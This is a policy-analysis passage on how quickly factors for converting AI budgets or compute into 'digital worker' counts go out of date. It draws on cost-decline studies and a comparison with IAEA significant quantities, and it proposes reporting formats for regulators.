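Suppose an agency calculated in September 2025 that its AI budget would pay for 1 million working days, and still used the same conversion rate a year later. Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought*, published in September 2026, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, the same budget would pay for about 13 million working days by September 2026. The agency's figure would have been too low by a factor of 1.9 after three months and 3.6 after six.

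Epoch AI based its estimate on five tests covering mathematics, science and games of skill. For each score, it tracked the cheapest model that could reach it at each date, including the cost of all the tokens the model used. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. In January 2025, answering about 81% correctly cost 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question, a 725-fold reduction.

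Costs fell at different rates for different tasks, by 39% to 43% a quarter for games (about 7- to 10-fold a year) and 50% to 52% for mathematics (about 16- to 19-fold). The decline also slows with time. It averaged 66% a quarter when a model first reached a given score and 32% two years later, equivalent to 75-fold and 4.7-fold a year if each rate held. A conversion factor for a new ability could therefore be badly out of date within months. An earlier Epoch AI study of prices found an even wider spread, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the level of performance.

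The 13-fold figure applies to conversions from money to work. Part of the price decline may come from cheaper hardware or lower profit margins, which don't change what an already installed chip can do. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which found a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year, attributes it to economic forces and to more efficient hardware and algorithms. If better algorithms accounted for a threefold gain over a year, for example, a year-old factor for converting a fixed set of chips into work would be a third of what it should be.

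Conversions from chips also become outdated when the mix of chips changes. Growth rates from Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index imply that the average number of agents per H100e rose about 1.8-fold in the year to mid-2026, not counting any improvement in the models.

It is unclear whether the price of finished work is falling as quickly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted prices for model quality and in August published a result for the price per completed task. He withdrew that result in November because the data couldn't support it. One of his revised estimates is compatible with anything from a 46% annual fall to a fourfold rise.

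This doesn't refute Epoch AI's finding. Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses per task, from July or August 2026, and applied it to all earlier months. His data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI identified as the cheapest for some level of performance. He says his data can't test the 13-fold decline.

His results per token are firmer. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the quality-adjusted price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The list prices of individual models fell by only 7% a year, so nearly all the improvement came from new models that performed better at similar prices. An agency that stayed with one model would have gained very little. One that always switched to the cheapest adequate model might have come closer to Epoch AI's rate, but Pplware notes that users don't switch that often.

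*Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about electronic circuits, shows how both findings can be true. The cost of reaching a given total score fell sharply, but on questions that both older and recent models answered fully, the median cost of a correct answer fell only from 5.2 to 3.9 cents. For any one question, a correct answer became more expensive because answer length grew faster than token prices fell. The median still fell because cheaper models could now answer correctly.

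The same year-old factor for converting a budget into work could therefore be off by 13 times for a buyer who always finds the cheapest route, or by about a third for one who pays the typical price of a correct answer. A report that uses such a factor should state which kind of buyer it assumes.

Another problem is that adjusting a conversion factor for model quality requires knowing how much more work one model can do than another, and a ranking doesn't show this. Zhu removed six tests from his capability scale because models might have seen the answers during training. The ranking of models hardly changed, but with one of his methods the estimated annual price decline dropped from 59% to 32%.

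### The nuclear comparison

Inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have used a fixed conversion of this kind for decades, from kilograms of nuclear material to "significant quantities". The *IAEA Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device can't be excluded. The values allow for losses in processing and manufacturing.

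| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium (less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 |

The glossary also estimates the time needed to turn each material into the metal parts of a weapon. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal takes 7 to 10 days. Pure compounds, mixtures and scrap take 1 to 3 weeks, and material in used reactor fuel takes 1 to 3 months. Uranium below 20% enrichment takes 3 to 12 months.

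Forty kilograms of plutonium is five significant quantities whether it is in metal or in used fuel, but inspectors have much less time to notice that the metal is missing. An AI report also needs to give both an amount and a time. The line on how much computing power Alder and Birch could redirect within a week is an attempt to do this.

A fixed factor works better for nuclear material than for chips because the physical properties that make plutonium usable in a weapon don't change from year to year, while better algorithms can greatly increase the work a chip does. The nuclear unit also has a narrower purpose, which is to help inspectors decide how much missing material they must be able to detect. A count of digital workers is supposed to cover everything from translation to hacking.

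The conversion times do depend on technology. The IAEA assumes that the necessary factories exist, the state has tested the processes, and the non-nuclear parts of the weapon are ready. The times leave out transport and final assembly. They are therefore cautious estimates for planning inspections, and a state without those factories would need longer.

Even the fixed quantities are disputed. An analysis published by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center repeats an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a US environmental group, that the IAEA should cut its significant quantities of plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth of their current values. The 40 kg of plutonium would then be about 40 significant quantities. If the NRDC is right, the agency could correct all its old records by multiplying the counts by about eight. Correcting old AI reports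 would take a different factor for each date, and probably for each model and task.

The IAEA doesn't rely on the fixed unit alone. After the discovery of undeclared nuclear material in some countries, it began considering each country's nuclear programme as a whole. It now writes an inspection plan for each country, based partly on the country's technical abilities and its cooperation with inspectors. If nuclear inspectors need a written account even with a stable unit, AI regulators probably need one even more.

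### Remedies and their cost to the reader

The easiest remedy is to keep the raw figures beside the converted ones. For Alder, the report would add 100,000 H100e, 8.5 trillion tokens a day and 8.5 million tokens per working day. If a later study found that a day's work takes half as many tokens, anyone could double the headline figure to 2 million. Readers with little time could skip these lines, but those who use them have to understand the units, because a fleet can look small by peak arithmetic and large by memory bandwidth, as the H20 example showed.

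Dated conversion factors would let readers see when a figure is out of date. A regulator could publish them every quarter and require all developers to use the same set. But a headline figure could then jump even if nothing physical had changed. If Alder went from 1 million digital workers to 3 million in a year, a legislator might assume it had tripled its chips. The report should therefore add a line that splits the increase, for example into 1.5 times as many chips and twice as much work per chip.

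A range such as "150,000 to 6.7 million" reflects the uncertainty but is harder for readers to use than a single number. They may dismiss it as useless or remember only the end that suits an argument. It would at least keep them from treating a 20% difference between two companies as meaningful.

Any error in a shared factor affects both companies equally, so it cancels out when a reader compares them. Suppose Alder and Birch share two of the three uncertain factors. The ratio between their capacities would be uncertain by a factor of 4.7, compared with 14.7 if each company had estimated all three separately. The regulator should give a range for the ratio as well as for each company's total.

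Reporting several measures restores the most information but takes the most time to read. The measures can also conflict, as they do for Alder and Birch, and the reader then has to decide which matters. In *Beyond Compute*, Watson (2025) proposes avoiding this by combining 13 factors into one score with fixed weights, such as 7% for training resources and 11% each for emergent capabilities and autonomy.

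A single score would be quick to read, but it would bring back the original problem. A system with 9 out of 10 for emergent capabilities and 3 for autonomy would score the same as one with 3 and 9, if everything else were equal, even though an overseer would want very different precautions for the two. The formula also adds up value alignment and deceptiveness without specifying whether a well-aligned system should get a high mark or a low one. Someone has to choose the weights too, and a legislature might prefer to choose them itself.

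A better way to save time is to choose a few measures that suit the decision and put the rest in an annex. For a committee concerned with security and the concentration of power, the entry on Birch might read:

*Birch has capacity for about 1 million digital workers (90% range 150,000 to 6.7 million, using conversion factors from November 2026). Its chief executive can direct 60% of this capacity with the safeguards off. Within a week, the company could raise the total to 5 million. Its agents complete 70% of eight-hour cybersecurity tasks and 10% of eight-hour office tasks.*

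A legislator could read this in under half a minute, and committee staff could use the annex to check the calculations.
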